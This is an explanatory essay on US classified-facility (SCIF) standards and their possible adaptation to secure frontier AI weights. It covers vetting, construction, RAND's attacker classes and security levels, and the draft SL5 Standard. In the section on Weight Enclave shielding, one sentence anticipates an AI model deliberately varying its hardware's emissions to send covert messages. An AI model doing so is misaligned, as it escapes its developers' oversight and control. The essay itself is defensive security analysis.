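# SCIF and classified-facility security standards as a model for protecting frontier AI weights

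## How a classified facility is built, approved and run

A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that a US intelligence agency has approved for storing, discussing or processing its most closely held material. Vetted people work there under fixed rules and usually leave their phones outside. Since 2024, several authors have proposed that companies protect the most capable AI models in much the same way, with isolated data centers, cleared staff and government help. Whether that can work depends a good deal on the rules for SCIFs, which are more ordinary than their reputation suggests.

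The main thing to protect is the file containing the model's weights. These are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. They hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone who copies the file and has suitable chips and fairly standard software can run the model without paying to train it, and can also train its safeguards away. The owner still has the original, so they may never notice the theft.

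### Clearing a person

Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is material about, or derived from, intelligence agencies' sources and methods. Agencies divide it into compartments, each with its own list of admitted people, so that one disloyal or careless employee can expose only part of it. SCI controls apply in addition to the three classification levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, rather than forming a fourth. The label "TS/SCI" means that someone holds a Top Secret clearance and is also eligible for SCI. That person still can't see anything in a compartment until an official admits them to it and briefs them, a step called indoctrination. Under the need-to-know rule, whoever holds the information must also judge, before each exchange, that the other person needs it for an official task.

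A person can apply for a clearance only if an agency or contractor sponsors them. The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire on past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. Adjudicators then decide whether to grant the clearance by weighing the findings against thirteen published guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence and financial problems. People who receive a clearance undergo continuous vetting, in which automated record checks largely replace the old reinvestigations every few years.

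Parts of the vetting process are changing. NISPPAC (2026), the advisory committee where officials and defense contractors discuss industrial security, heard in March 2026 that a new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire had gone to its first 2,500 users. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most contractor vetting, was also enrolling contractors in an FBI continuous-monitoring service that uses stored fingerprints. The Department of Energy now reinvestigates a person only when continuous vetting turns up something questionable.

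The clearance process turns away few people. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which gives contractors due process before they lose a clearance, told the committee that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. That figure covers only people whom an employer had already chosen to sponsor, so it probably understates how much the prospect of an investigation deters people. Even so, much of the protection probably has to come after entry, from compartments and monitoring. The process is also slow. In March, the backlog was 3,000 cases at the tier that covers Top Secret and SCI, and contractors complained of delays in getting cleared people admitted to compartments. An Air Force pilot program cut processing times for this step by 60 to 80 percent, which recovered about $100 million a year in billable work.

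### From sponsor to building site

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually called ICD 705, governs these rooms. It allows people to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited SCIF. The head of an intelligence agency accredits SCIFs and may delegate that power to one named accrediting official. A company cannot approve its own facility, even if it pays for the construction, so it needs a government sponsor before it designs one. In practice, that means having a contract whose work requires a SCIF.

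The building rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). This version, 1.5.1, added a chapter on officers of allied intelligence services and kept the March 2020 construction rules.

Work starts with a risk assessment. The accrediting official and a site security manager consider who might attack, how the site is vulnerable, how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. They also find out who else occupies the building and its neighbors. The official may then accept a non-standard method if it protects at least as well as the standard one. Building below or above the standard requires a waiver, and the official who accredits a SCIF cannot also grant its waivers. Exceeding the standard probably requires a waiver because ICD 705 requires agencies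 to build SCIFs that other agencies can use too, which is easier if all the rooms are alike. This restriction makes the standard an awkward starting point for a company that expects unusually capable attackers.

Some practitioners doubt that officials still weigh risk in this way. A commentary from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, argues that without the directive's risk-managed approach, agencies do not properly assess whether an upgrade is worth its price.

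Next, the site security manager writes a construction security plan, which the accrediting official must approve before anyone awards the building contract. The official also approves the design concept and the final design before construction starts. The plan covers how to handle drawings and how to control the site through identity checks, random searches, vehicle inspections, and barriers between builders and any classified work already under way. The manager inspects the site periodically and must report any violation within three business days. Inside the United States, the builders should be US citizens working for US companies, though the official can accept others with extra precautions. Builders there generally do not need clearances. Abroad, the requirements become stricter as the threat rises. In the more dangerous countries, only Americans with Top Secret clearances may close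 up the walls and paint them, because someone could hide a listening device during that work.

### Walls, doors and alarms

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests three wall designs. Wall A has three layers of ⅝-inch plasterboard, one outside and two inside, on ordinary metal or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing fill between the studs and sealant at floor and ceiling. Wall B adds steel mesh, welded or screwed to the inner side of the studs every six inches. Wall C uses half-inch plywood in place of the mesh.

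The choice depends mostly on storage. In closed storage, staff lock all SCI in a government-approved safe when they are not using it. In open storage, material can stay out while the room is empty. Servers that hold model weights day and night would count as open storage, because staff cannot lock a running cluster in a safe.

The other factor is security in depth, meaning outer layers of protection that make guards more likely to detect an intruder before the intruder reaches the SCIF. A fenced compound with a controlled gate, a guarded military base or a ring of alarmed offices can count. If the accrediting official accepts such a layer, the SCIF's walls can be lighter and the guards can take longer to arrive.

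| Use of the room (inside the US) | Suggested wall | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Closed storage | A: plasterboard | 15 minutes |
| Open storage with security in depth | A: plasterboard | 15 minutes |
| Open storage without it | B: steel mesh, or C: plywood | 5 minutes |
| Secure working area (SCI used, never stored) | A: plasterboard | 15 minutes |

The walls alone delay an intruder only briefly. In its rules for facilities abroad, the Center treats Walls B and C as giving five minutes of protection against forced entry, about as long as the guards have to get there, so the scheme works only if the alarm works and someone responds to it.

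A vault is an option for harder cases. It needs eight inches of reinforced concrete, or quarter-inch steel plate where concrete is impractical, and a certified vault door. At the most threatened sites abroad, the Center discourages open storage and requires a vault for it. An ordinary SCIF has one primary door, which may be solid wood 1¾ inches thick, with an approved deadbolt, combination lock and access control device. Any additional door needs a justification, such as the fire code. Windows do not open, and those less than 18 feet above the ground need alarms and protection against break-in. Any duct through the wall with an opening larger than 96 square inches needs bars or a grille, with some exceptions for narrow openings.

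The specification covers sound as thoroughly as forced entry. Wall A meets Sound Class 3, which means roughly that someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but cannot make out the words. Rooms with amplified sound, such as conference rooms, need a stricter rating. A separate chapter sorts portable devices that can record by risk and sets out prohibitions and precautions.

Inside a SCIF, agencies can mark off compartmented areas for people admitted to a particular program:

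- In a Type I area, staff view and process compartmented material at workstations. They may not discuss or store it there.
- A Type II area is a soundproofed office or conference room for discussion, again without storage.
- A Type III area also allows storage, and everyone with free access to it must have been briefed into every compartment it holds.

These areas rely on simple measures. The Center suggests turning screens away from the door and fitting them with privacy filters to guard against shoulder surfing. It forbids separate alarms and spin-dial locks on the inner doors.

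All this describes an office for documents, conversations and terminals. In *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), Fisher, a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, writes that American companies have more than ten thousand secure areas, and that most people would notice little about them beyond the odd locks, heavy doors and missing phones. That description fits plasterboard and wooden doors much better than Fisher's other description of a well-built SCIF, as a small fortress that no eavesdropper can penetrate. SCIFs range from the size of a shipping container to a whole building, and some are used for assembling hardware, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* (2025), which puts their cost at $350 to $1,000 per square foot.

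The specification has separate rules for aircraft, ships and submarines but no chapter on data centers. It tells builders to keep openings in the perimeter to a minimum and to bring electricity in at a single point where they can. Those rules suit an office but are hard to follow in a hall of AI chips that draws many megawatts and needs cooling to match. Contractors reported a data center working group with the intelligence agencies in NISPPAC's *Transcript of the 74th Meeting of the National Industrial Security Program Policy* (2025), and the draft SL5 Standard of March 2026 rewrites the SCIF rules for AI data centers. Accrediting a room does not establish that the computers in it are secure. Classified computer systems go through their own authorization, which took 64 days on average for contractors' systems under the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, as NISPPAC heard in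 March 2026.

### Leaking signals

Screens, cables and processors give off faint electromagnetic signals, and a nearby receiver can sometimes recover the information from them. The government calls the measures against this TEMPEST. An official called the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority reviews the plans of each SCIF and recommends countermeasures such as foil behind the plasterboard, filters, or a break in a metal pipe that would otherwise carry a signal out through the wall.

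Under version 1.5.1, the TEMPEST authority orders shielding only when electronic equipment in the SCIF processes information and its signals would still be too strong at the edge of the space that security staff can inspect. A room deep inside a large guarded site may need none. Some SCIFs therefore fit Fisher's description of a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves, but the standard does not require every SCIF to be one.

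The reviewers are also scarce. Kathy Andrews of Northrop Grumman complained to NISPPAC (2024) that there was no government-wide policy for applying ICD 705 and TEMPEST, and doubted that the government could staff the work. By May 2025 Andrews was asking the government to accept tests by companies' own TEMPEST professionals. An AI company that wants the same review would have to wait for the same reviewers.

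### Accreditation and after

When construction is finished, the accrediting official checks the facility and its paperwork against the rules and, if satisfied, accredits it. The agency enters the SCIF in a central inventory, and other agencies may use it unless it depends on a waiver. Contractors told NISPPAC in March 2026 that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. The real-estate firm Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, construction and accreditation together take 12 to 24 months or longer. An AI developer could release several generations of models in either period.

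Approval is not permanent. The accrediting official or an appointee inspects the facility, and since version 1.5 the inspection rules have also covered technical surveillance countermeasures, which include searches for hidden listening devices. According to Adamo Security's *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, an accreditation must now carry an expiry date where one applies, and a SCIF needs a new letter to operate past that date. If an agency withdraws accreditation, SCI work in the room must stop, but the room can regain its status within a year if its owner has kept it under Secret-level control.

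ICD 705 long let agencies keep running older SCIFs under the standard that applied at their last accreditation. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence issued a memorandum that, according to Fisher, requires all SCIFs in the United States, and the similar facilities that house special access programs, to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. The stated reason was that China, Russia and others had become much better at intercepting signals since 2010. Contractors spent 2025 drawing up compliance plans, many of them due that December, and complained at the May meeting that agencies were setting different dates and not responding to the plans.

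The common deadline no longer seems to apply. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) reports that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for these plans on May 4, 2026, leaving individual programs and sponsors to set their own timing. Fisher, writing in July, still gives the 2028 date and does not mention the withdrawal. Cushman & Wakefield's account is more specific and probably the better guide to the current rules, although its advice to keep building comes from a firm that makes its money from property.

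Accounts of the stricter shielding requirements also conflict. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a law-firm alert, describes a new ICD 705 already in force, with radio shielding built into walls, ceilings and doors, and predicts that many existing SCIFs will need a complete rebuild. But in March 2026 contractors were still waiting for the revised standard on physical and technical security, and Cushman & Wakefield treats version 1.5.1 as the governing baseline after the May withdrawal, with a revision still to come. The alert most likely described the expected rules as if they had already taken effect.

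Requirements appear to be moving toward more shielding, though the timing is less clear. Christopher Stolkey, who speaks for contractors on physical security, warned NISPPAC that a TEMPEST risk tool under development tended to rate every scenario "high risk", which would push companies into expensive retrofits regardless of their actual exposure. Anyone designing a SCIF now has to build to version 1.5.1 and should probably leave space in the walls and money in the budget for shielding.

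## Choosing the attacker to defend against

An official who accredits a SCIF starts with a fairly settled idea of who might try to get in. An AI company has to choose which attacker to defend against, and that choice determines most of the cost. Good corporate security will keep out most criminals, but an intelligence agency that has made the theft a top priority is much harder to stop, and some of the defenses against it don't exist yet. The best-known argument for preparing against such an agency is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024.

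### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work of a human expert, by about 2027. He expected the stronger systems that followed to decide military competition between states. A state that copied the weights would get the result of years of work and enormous spending. He worried most that a state would steal a model that could do AI research by itself, run many copies to improve its own AI, and erase the American lead. The two countries would then be racing, with no time left to make the next models safe.

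He then argued that intelligence agencies can carry out such thefts. State hackers or less capable ones have infiltrated an airgapped atomic weapons program, broken into phones using only the phone number, and stolen 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He expected governments to spend billions of dollars and assign thousands of people to such thefts once they understood what AI was worth.

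He thought the companies were far from ready. Google DeepMind, which he thought probably had the best security of them, put itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. The Washington Times (2024) reported the same month that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had met insiders at the leading labs and found weak protection against espionage. Defenses against a state also need new hardware and new cluster designs, which take years to develop. A company that waited until its models were dangerous would have to stop work or risk a state stealing them.

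This argument holds even if the 2027 date is wrong, as long as models become worth a top-priority operation before companies can finish the defenses.

Aschenbrenner listed what he thought those defenses would include:

- airgapped data centers, guarded like the most secure military bases, both for training models and for running them (inference)
- SCIFs as the workplace for all research staff
- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring, and less freedom to leave the job
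- strict limits on what each person knows
- approval by several people before any code runs
- hardware that keeps data encrypted during use, and close scrutiny of everyone who supplies hardware
- few outside software dependencies, and networks that meet the general requirements for TS/SCI
- continuing penetration tests, or staged break-ins, by the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body

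The SCIFs, clearances, information limits and TS/SCI networks come from classified practice, but encrypted computation and a rule covering every piece of code do not. The airgapped inference cluster would probably hurt a company most, because customers reach a commercial model over the internet. Aschenbrenner included it because he expected inference clusters to outgrow training clusters and to run the automated researchers, so the same weights would be stored there.

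Aschenbrenner concluded that these measures would work only with government help, but his evidence is thin. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably steal the weights despite an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project could reduce the probability to single digits. Aschenbrenner did not explain how the expert reached this estimate or say what period it covered. He also admitted that the government's own security record was imperfect, and the 22 million stolen files were records from the vetting system he wanted companies to adopt. His better argument is that a government has the legal power to vet people far more intrusively than an employer can, and to threaten them with prison for leaks.

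### The cost of slowing down

The usual objection is that security on this scale would slow American research enough to defeat its own purpose. Aschenbrenner replied that this confuses a company's interest with the country's. A company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown alone loses ground to its rivals, so each company spends too little on security. If all of them accepted it, the country would keep 90 percent of its pace and protect the results. He added that a gradual build-up would disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown later.

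The point about incentives seems right, and it favors a common requirement over voluntary promises. The numerical argument is weaker, because Aschenbrenner compared keeping 90 percent of the lead with keeping none, which assumes that everything leaks without better security. If half of the valuable results leak today, and the lead is measured as research speed multiplied by the share of results kept secret, a 10 percent slowdown preserves the lead if security raises the share kept from 50 to about 56 percent. If research slowed by half, security would have to stop every leak to preserve the lead. Whether the slowdown is justified therefore depends on its size and the current rate of leakage, neither of which anyone has measured well.

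The highest level of protection could also require massive investment and up to five years of research and development, according to the forum post *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights*. A company would be paying for that work while its competitors released new models.

### Did the secrets leak?

Aschenbrenner also predicted that American labs would leak the key technical breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 at the latest. He thought these algorithmic insights needed protection years before the weights did, and that keeping them secret could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

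No publicly known theft confirms the forecast. Two incidents predate it: the theft of AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023, and a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system in which, according to the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker took information about the company's technology. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that nobody took weights or breached the core networks. In July 2026, just after the forecast period ended, the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) uses that incident to argue against racing ahead with weak security.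 These cases suggest that people with far fewer resources than a state can get into AI companies' systems, but none involves a known transfer of breakthroughs to China.

China's progress is harder to interpret. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described the company as quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, this is what we would expect to see if secrets had leaked. But Chinese researchers may have found similar methods themselves, or learned from the outputs of American models. The lack of a known theft is weak evidence against a leak, because well-resourced attackers often go undetected for years. The forecast is best treated as unconfirmed, and it may stay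 that way for a long time.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

For details of what protection would require, Aschenbrenner referred readers to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work on US national security. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 6 government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and defines a security level (SL) to match each class.

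| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attacker | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 person, several days | $1,000 | hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | 1 professional, several weeks | $10,000 | lone professional hacker | SL2 |
| OC3 | 10 professionals, several months | $1 million | crime syndicate, or an insider | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency | SL4 |
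| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | SL5 |

The budgets exclude equipment and access that the attacker already has, which can take a state decades to build up. An insider belongs in OC3 despite having little money, because the company has already given them access. The leading states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The choice between SL4 and SL5 therefore depends on whether a company expects to be one of a state's few highest priorities. Aschenbrenner in effect argues that the top AI companies will be.

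The authors then collected 38 attack vectors, or ways to advance toward the weights. They accepted a vector if they found a real case of it, if several experts vouched for cases that were not public, or if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely. The experts scored each vector for each class of attacker on a five-point scale, where each point stands for a band of 20 percentage points. These are some of the scores that RAND gives, turned back into chances of success:

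| Way in | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribing employees | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| A large stock of unknown software flaws | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Evading physical access controls | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Digital access to an airgapped network | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
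| Armed break-in | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Side channels, including leaked signals | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

These numbers are a rough center of expert opinion rather than averages. The experts assumed that the target was an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection, except that for a vector aimed at a particular defense, such as an air gap, they assumed that the defense was in place. Success means that the attacker got closer to the weights, and stealing them may take several such steps in a row.

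Nine vectors in the full table are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for a state, although the accompanying text counts eight. SCIF rules and clearances are meant to stop four of the nine: leaked signals, evasion of access controls, armed break-ins and planted employees. This is a good reason to borrow from classified practice, since most corporate security teams have never had to face these threats. But the same state also has a better than 80 percent chance of success with unknown software flaws, compromised suppliers and deception. Physical security does very little to stop those, and an attacker may need only one of them to steal the weights.

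### What each level requires

RAND generally assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose attacker had more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with the attack vector that the measure blocks. RAND then adjusted the levels with the experts and added redundancy, because any single defense may fail. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight.

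At SL3, a company keeps its weights in a few central, restricted places. Staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company runs an insider threat program, sweeps the premises for intruders and unauthorized devices, and hires an elite outside team to attack it. SL3 also borrows the government standards that defense contractors follow for sensitive but unclassified information, not the standards for SCIFs.

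SL4 adopts some SCIF measures. The company bans personal devices near the weights, protects the storage against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks, and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. Two other SL4 measures have no close equivalent in the rules for secure rooms. The first is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the rest of the machine. The second is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Weights take up terabytes, far more than written answers, and a two-terabyte file would need about 23 days to pass through a connection limited to one megabyte per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this limit. Some thought it extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others expected it to fail and seriously disrupt normal work.

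Under SL5, a company keeps its weights on a completely isolated network, except for those used to serve customers. It supervises every visitor, adds noise and delays to hide leaked signals, and makes critical hardware and software itself or buys them from an extremely reliable source. The clearest link to classified practice is a single entry that calls for protection equivalent to that for TS/SCI. Most of the other SL5 measures go beyond ICD 705's requirements for a room.

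The difference comes partly from what is being protected. A SCIF exists so that approved people can read secrets. Hardly anyone needs to read a model's weights, because researchers and customers mostly need the model's outputs. A company can therefore try to keep even trusted employees from ever holding a copy, which an intelligence agency can't do with a report its analysts have to read. The large size of the file also helps prevent copying.

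In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was impossible at the time and expected it to require help from the national security community. RAND has since published a design for SL5 inference data centers. It defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Because the experts disagreed so widely, the single-digit estimate from Aschenbrenner's one expert carries little weight.

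### Where the companies stood in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places them below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

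Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, especially as RAND never meant its levels to serve as a formal standard. But it does little to weaken the main finding that the companies, whether slightly above or slightly below SL3, are well short of SL4. Faisal notes that Anthropic said in its August risk report that state attackers with new chains of software flaws were "out of scope" for its safeguards, and that no frontier developer could stop them. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had likewise described its security measures as protection against non-state attackers.

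RAND generally advises finishing one security level before paying for the next, so a company that has not completed SL3 would usually gain more from restricting access to its weights than from shielding its walls. RAND makes an exception for measures that take years when the deadline is near. Secure buildings fall under this exception because a SCIF takes so long to build and accredit.

### What a secure building cannot hold

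Algorithmic insights are much harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories. Someone can reveal one in a short conversation or by leaving it on a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) describes 44 attack vectors and five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker.

SCIF rules cover conversations and screens only inside the room, so they don't constrain an engineer who takes a job with a competitor. Aschenbrenner still thought these secrets could be defended. He guessed that only dozens of people at a company need the key details of a given breakthrough, and he pointed to trading firms that keep methods secret even though an employee could explain them to a rival in an hour. His guess is hard to reconcile with RAND's view that many researchers and engineers need to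 know a model's architecture. If RAND is right, narrow compartments would interfere with much daily work.

Distillation can transfer many of a model's abilities to an outsider who never enters the facility or copies the weights. The outsider sends the model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a warning about distillation. RAND had given an OC5 attacker a 40 to 60 percent chance of making progress this way and noted that the threat could change very quickly. Companies can limit how many questions each account asks, but an attacker can open more accounts. Walls and air gaps don't protect a publicly sold model from distillation, because customers pay to receive its answers.

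The smallest proposal to borrow from classified practice is meant for a much weaker attacker, an outside auditor who might leak what they see. Auditors often want to look inside a model instead of only questioning it, and developers worry about leaks. Under the proposal, auditors would examine the model in a SCIF-like room on the developer's premises, where they could leave their phones outside, work on the developer's machines and let staff check their notes before they go. The room would need no government sponsor or accreditation, since it would hold no SCI. It would do nothing to stop a foreign intelligence agency, but developers could find it harder to refuse an audit on security grounds.

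## Adapting the facility rules to an AI data center

ICD 705 covers rooms, so a company that wants to protect model weights has to extend it to racks of chips, cables between sites and training data. The Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, has made probably the most detailed public attempt. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of its rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is intended mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research and uses its best model mostly internally.

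The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, so it lists only additions and changes to that catalog. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) had recommended overlays a month earlier. It found that the common security standards were not designed for AI training and that, outside classified settings, they rarely deal adequately with leaked signals.

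### The site and the Red Zone

Every machine with a network path to protected information must stand in a Red Zone, a space built to SCIF rules. Other areas are Black Zones, which can be in the same building but on separate networks. A company worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys can apply a smaller part of ICD 705 than one that also fears sabotage or the theft of research methods. Either way, the draft tightens several of the rules for rooms and relaxes one:

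| Subject | Ordinary SCIF in the US | Red Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | allowed if they do not open | none, unless a safety code requires them |
| Radio shielding | where the TEMPEST authority finds a need | always, planned into the building |
| Entrances | approved door, lock and access control | two interlocking doors with sensors at every entrance |
| People inside | anyone admitted to the material | at least two people from the top vetting tier at all times |
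| Wireless devices | restricted according to risk | none |
| Final approval | government official | the company's own security chief or site manager |

The interlocking doors stop people from following an employee in or sharing a pass. Separate power conditioning stops outsiders from using the electricity supply to infer what the machines are doing.

The draft adopts SCIF construction for walls without requiring anything stronger. Walls that hold for about five minutes may be enough against a burglar, but probably not against an armed team sent by a state. Thiergart and colleagues accept that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for data centers.

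Maintenance is another problem. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, reports that hardware failures in large AI data centers occur daily and sometimes hourly. In a Red Zone, a vendor's technician would need a continuous escort from the top vetting tier, and the company would have to log everything the technician did. A large site would need many escorts or have to leave broken machines in place longer. Designers also have to bring in power and cooling without weakening the perimeter, and the draft does not resolve how to isolate systems that several Red Zones share.

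### The network and the Weight Enclave

The SL5 Network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Staff can use it from another building, such as an office in San Francisco, if that building is also a Red Zone and an encrypted link connects the two sites. The term "airgapped" is slightly loose for this network, because only encryption and guarded cables separate it from the outside between sites.

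Inside the network, one or more Weight Enclaves hold the systems that need direct access to the weights. These systems train and fine-tune the model, run it, and let researchers study its internal workings. An enclave resembles a compartmented area inside a SCIF. The main difference is that an enclave restricts which programs can run as well as which people can enter.

Only tested, cryptographically signed code may run in the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there, so a researcher can't type a command and immediately try it on the weights. This removes an easy route for a malicious insider or a hacked account, but it would slow down researchers who rely on many small experiments. As a compromise, AI-written research code can run in confined environments on the wider SL5 Network. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, including one from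 the top vetting tier.

The proposal requires the enclave's racks to have their own radio shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power, between 1 kHz and 10 GHz. This shielding is a backup in case the building's shielding fails. It is also meant to guard against a future AI model that deliberately varies its hardware's emissions to send messages. The proposal leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

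The enclave has to hold training checkpoints as well as the finished weights. A company saves checkpoints regularly so that it can resume training after a failure. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, so it must be stored as securely as the finished weights.

### A limit on outgoing data

The enclave's outgoing connection has a hardware speed limit, like the one RAND lists at SL4. The limit is meant to work even if an attacker has defeated the other defenses undetected.

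A hypothetical example shows how much protection this gives. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Suppose each running copy of the model writes 50 tokens (word fragments) per second, at about four bytes per token. Each copy then produces about 200 bytes per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for the weights to leave | Copies whose full output fits |
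|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 62,500 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 625 |
| 10 kbit/s | 51 years | 6 |

The two right-hand columns are linked. One copy would take about 317 years to write 2 terabytes of text, the size of the weights, so a connection just wide enough for *N* copies could carry the weights out in 317/*N* years. Limiting bandwidth works very well for a few copies and quite well for a few hundred. But a company running 100,000 copies would need a 160 Mbit/s connection, which could carry the weights out in 28 hours.

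Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing how much text has to leave the enclave. The company could delete the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the answer, summarize results inside the enclave, or have the model write brief experiment plans for less capable models outside to carry out. If only a twentieth of the text left the enclave, the 100,000 copies would need 8 Mbit/s and the theft would take 23 days. That gives a security team some time to notice, but it is little protection against an attacker prepared to spend years. For the theft to take ten years, only about one part in 3,000 of the text could leave.

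The method fails when the required output is no longer small compared with the weights. This could happen with a small model, a very large number of users, or a model that produces video. A company should also base its calculation on the smallest version of the weights that a thief could still use, which may be much smaller than the original file. The limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, which can fit on a page. The draft requires other controls if the size assumption fails, but it doesn't specify which would be sufficient. It also leaves each company to calculate the speed limit.

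Larger transfers have to go on hand-carried encrypted drives. The hardware limit doesn't apply to these drives, so their security depends on encryption, dual approval and the people carrying them.

The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts, so a company could not sell public access to a model kept on it. The authors argue that a company at this stage will increasingly get its value from automated internal research rather than from selling access. That may prove true, but AI companies currently depend on customers. A company could keep its strongest model inside the network and sell weaker ones, but it would give up revenue from its best product for as long as that model needed this protection. If it also put the strongest model's weights on an ordinary commercial cluster, an attacker could steal them there. RAND's separate design for inference data centers is therefore more relevant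 to a company that wants to sell its best model.

### The chips

A secure room doesn't protect the weights from a hacked computer inside it. The draft therefore adds requirements that have no counterpart in ICD 705. It requires AI chips that can protect data even when an attacker controls the server they are plugged into. The chip receives encrypted data, blocks the server from its memory, decrypts the data, does the computation, and encrypts the results before restoring the server's access. It also encrypts traffic to other chips, rejects unsigned code, resists physical tampering, and can prove its identity and which firmware it is running.

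Current chips don't fully meet the requirements. When the draft appeared, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on a protected part of the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. Commercial chip makers also excluded physical attacks from the threats their products were meant to withstand. That is a serious problem if the expected attacker can bribe a technician or intercept a delivery.

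The paper also notes that a chip may check that each operation is approved but miss a sequence of approved operations that together leak data. It suggests two possible solutions. The chip's firmware could check the whole sequence, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, engineers could combine operations into larger blocks and verify those, which needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

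Companies have to request these features before the chip maker finalizes its design. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have little bargaining power because so few firms make this hardware. The task force lists the availability of suitable chips as an open question, and I expect a lack of them to be one of the most likely causes of delay.

### Links between sites

The SCIF rules require protected cabling, such as hardened and alarmed conduit, only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues require it for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even when the traffic is encrypted. The extra layer makes sense if the attacker may know of a flaw in the encryption equipment. Protected cabling is practical between neighboring buildings but much less so across a continent.

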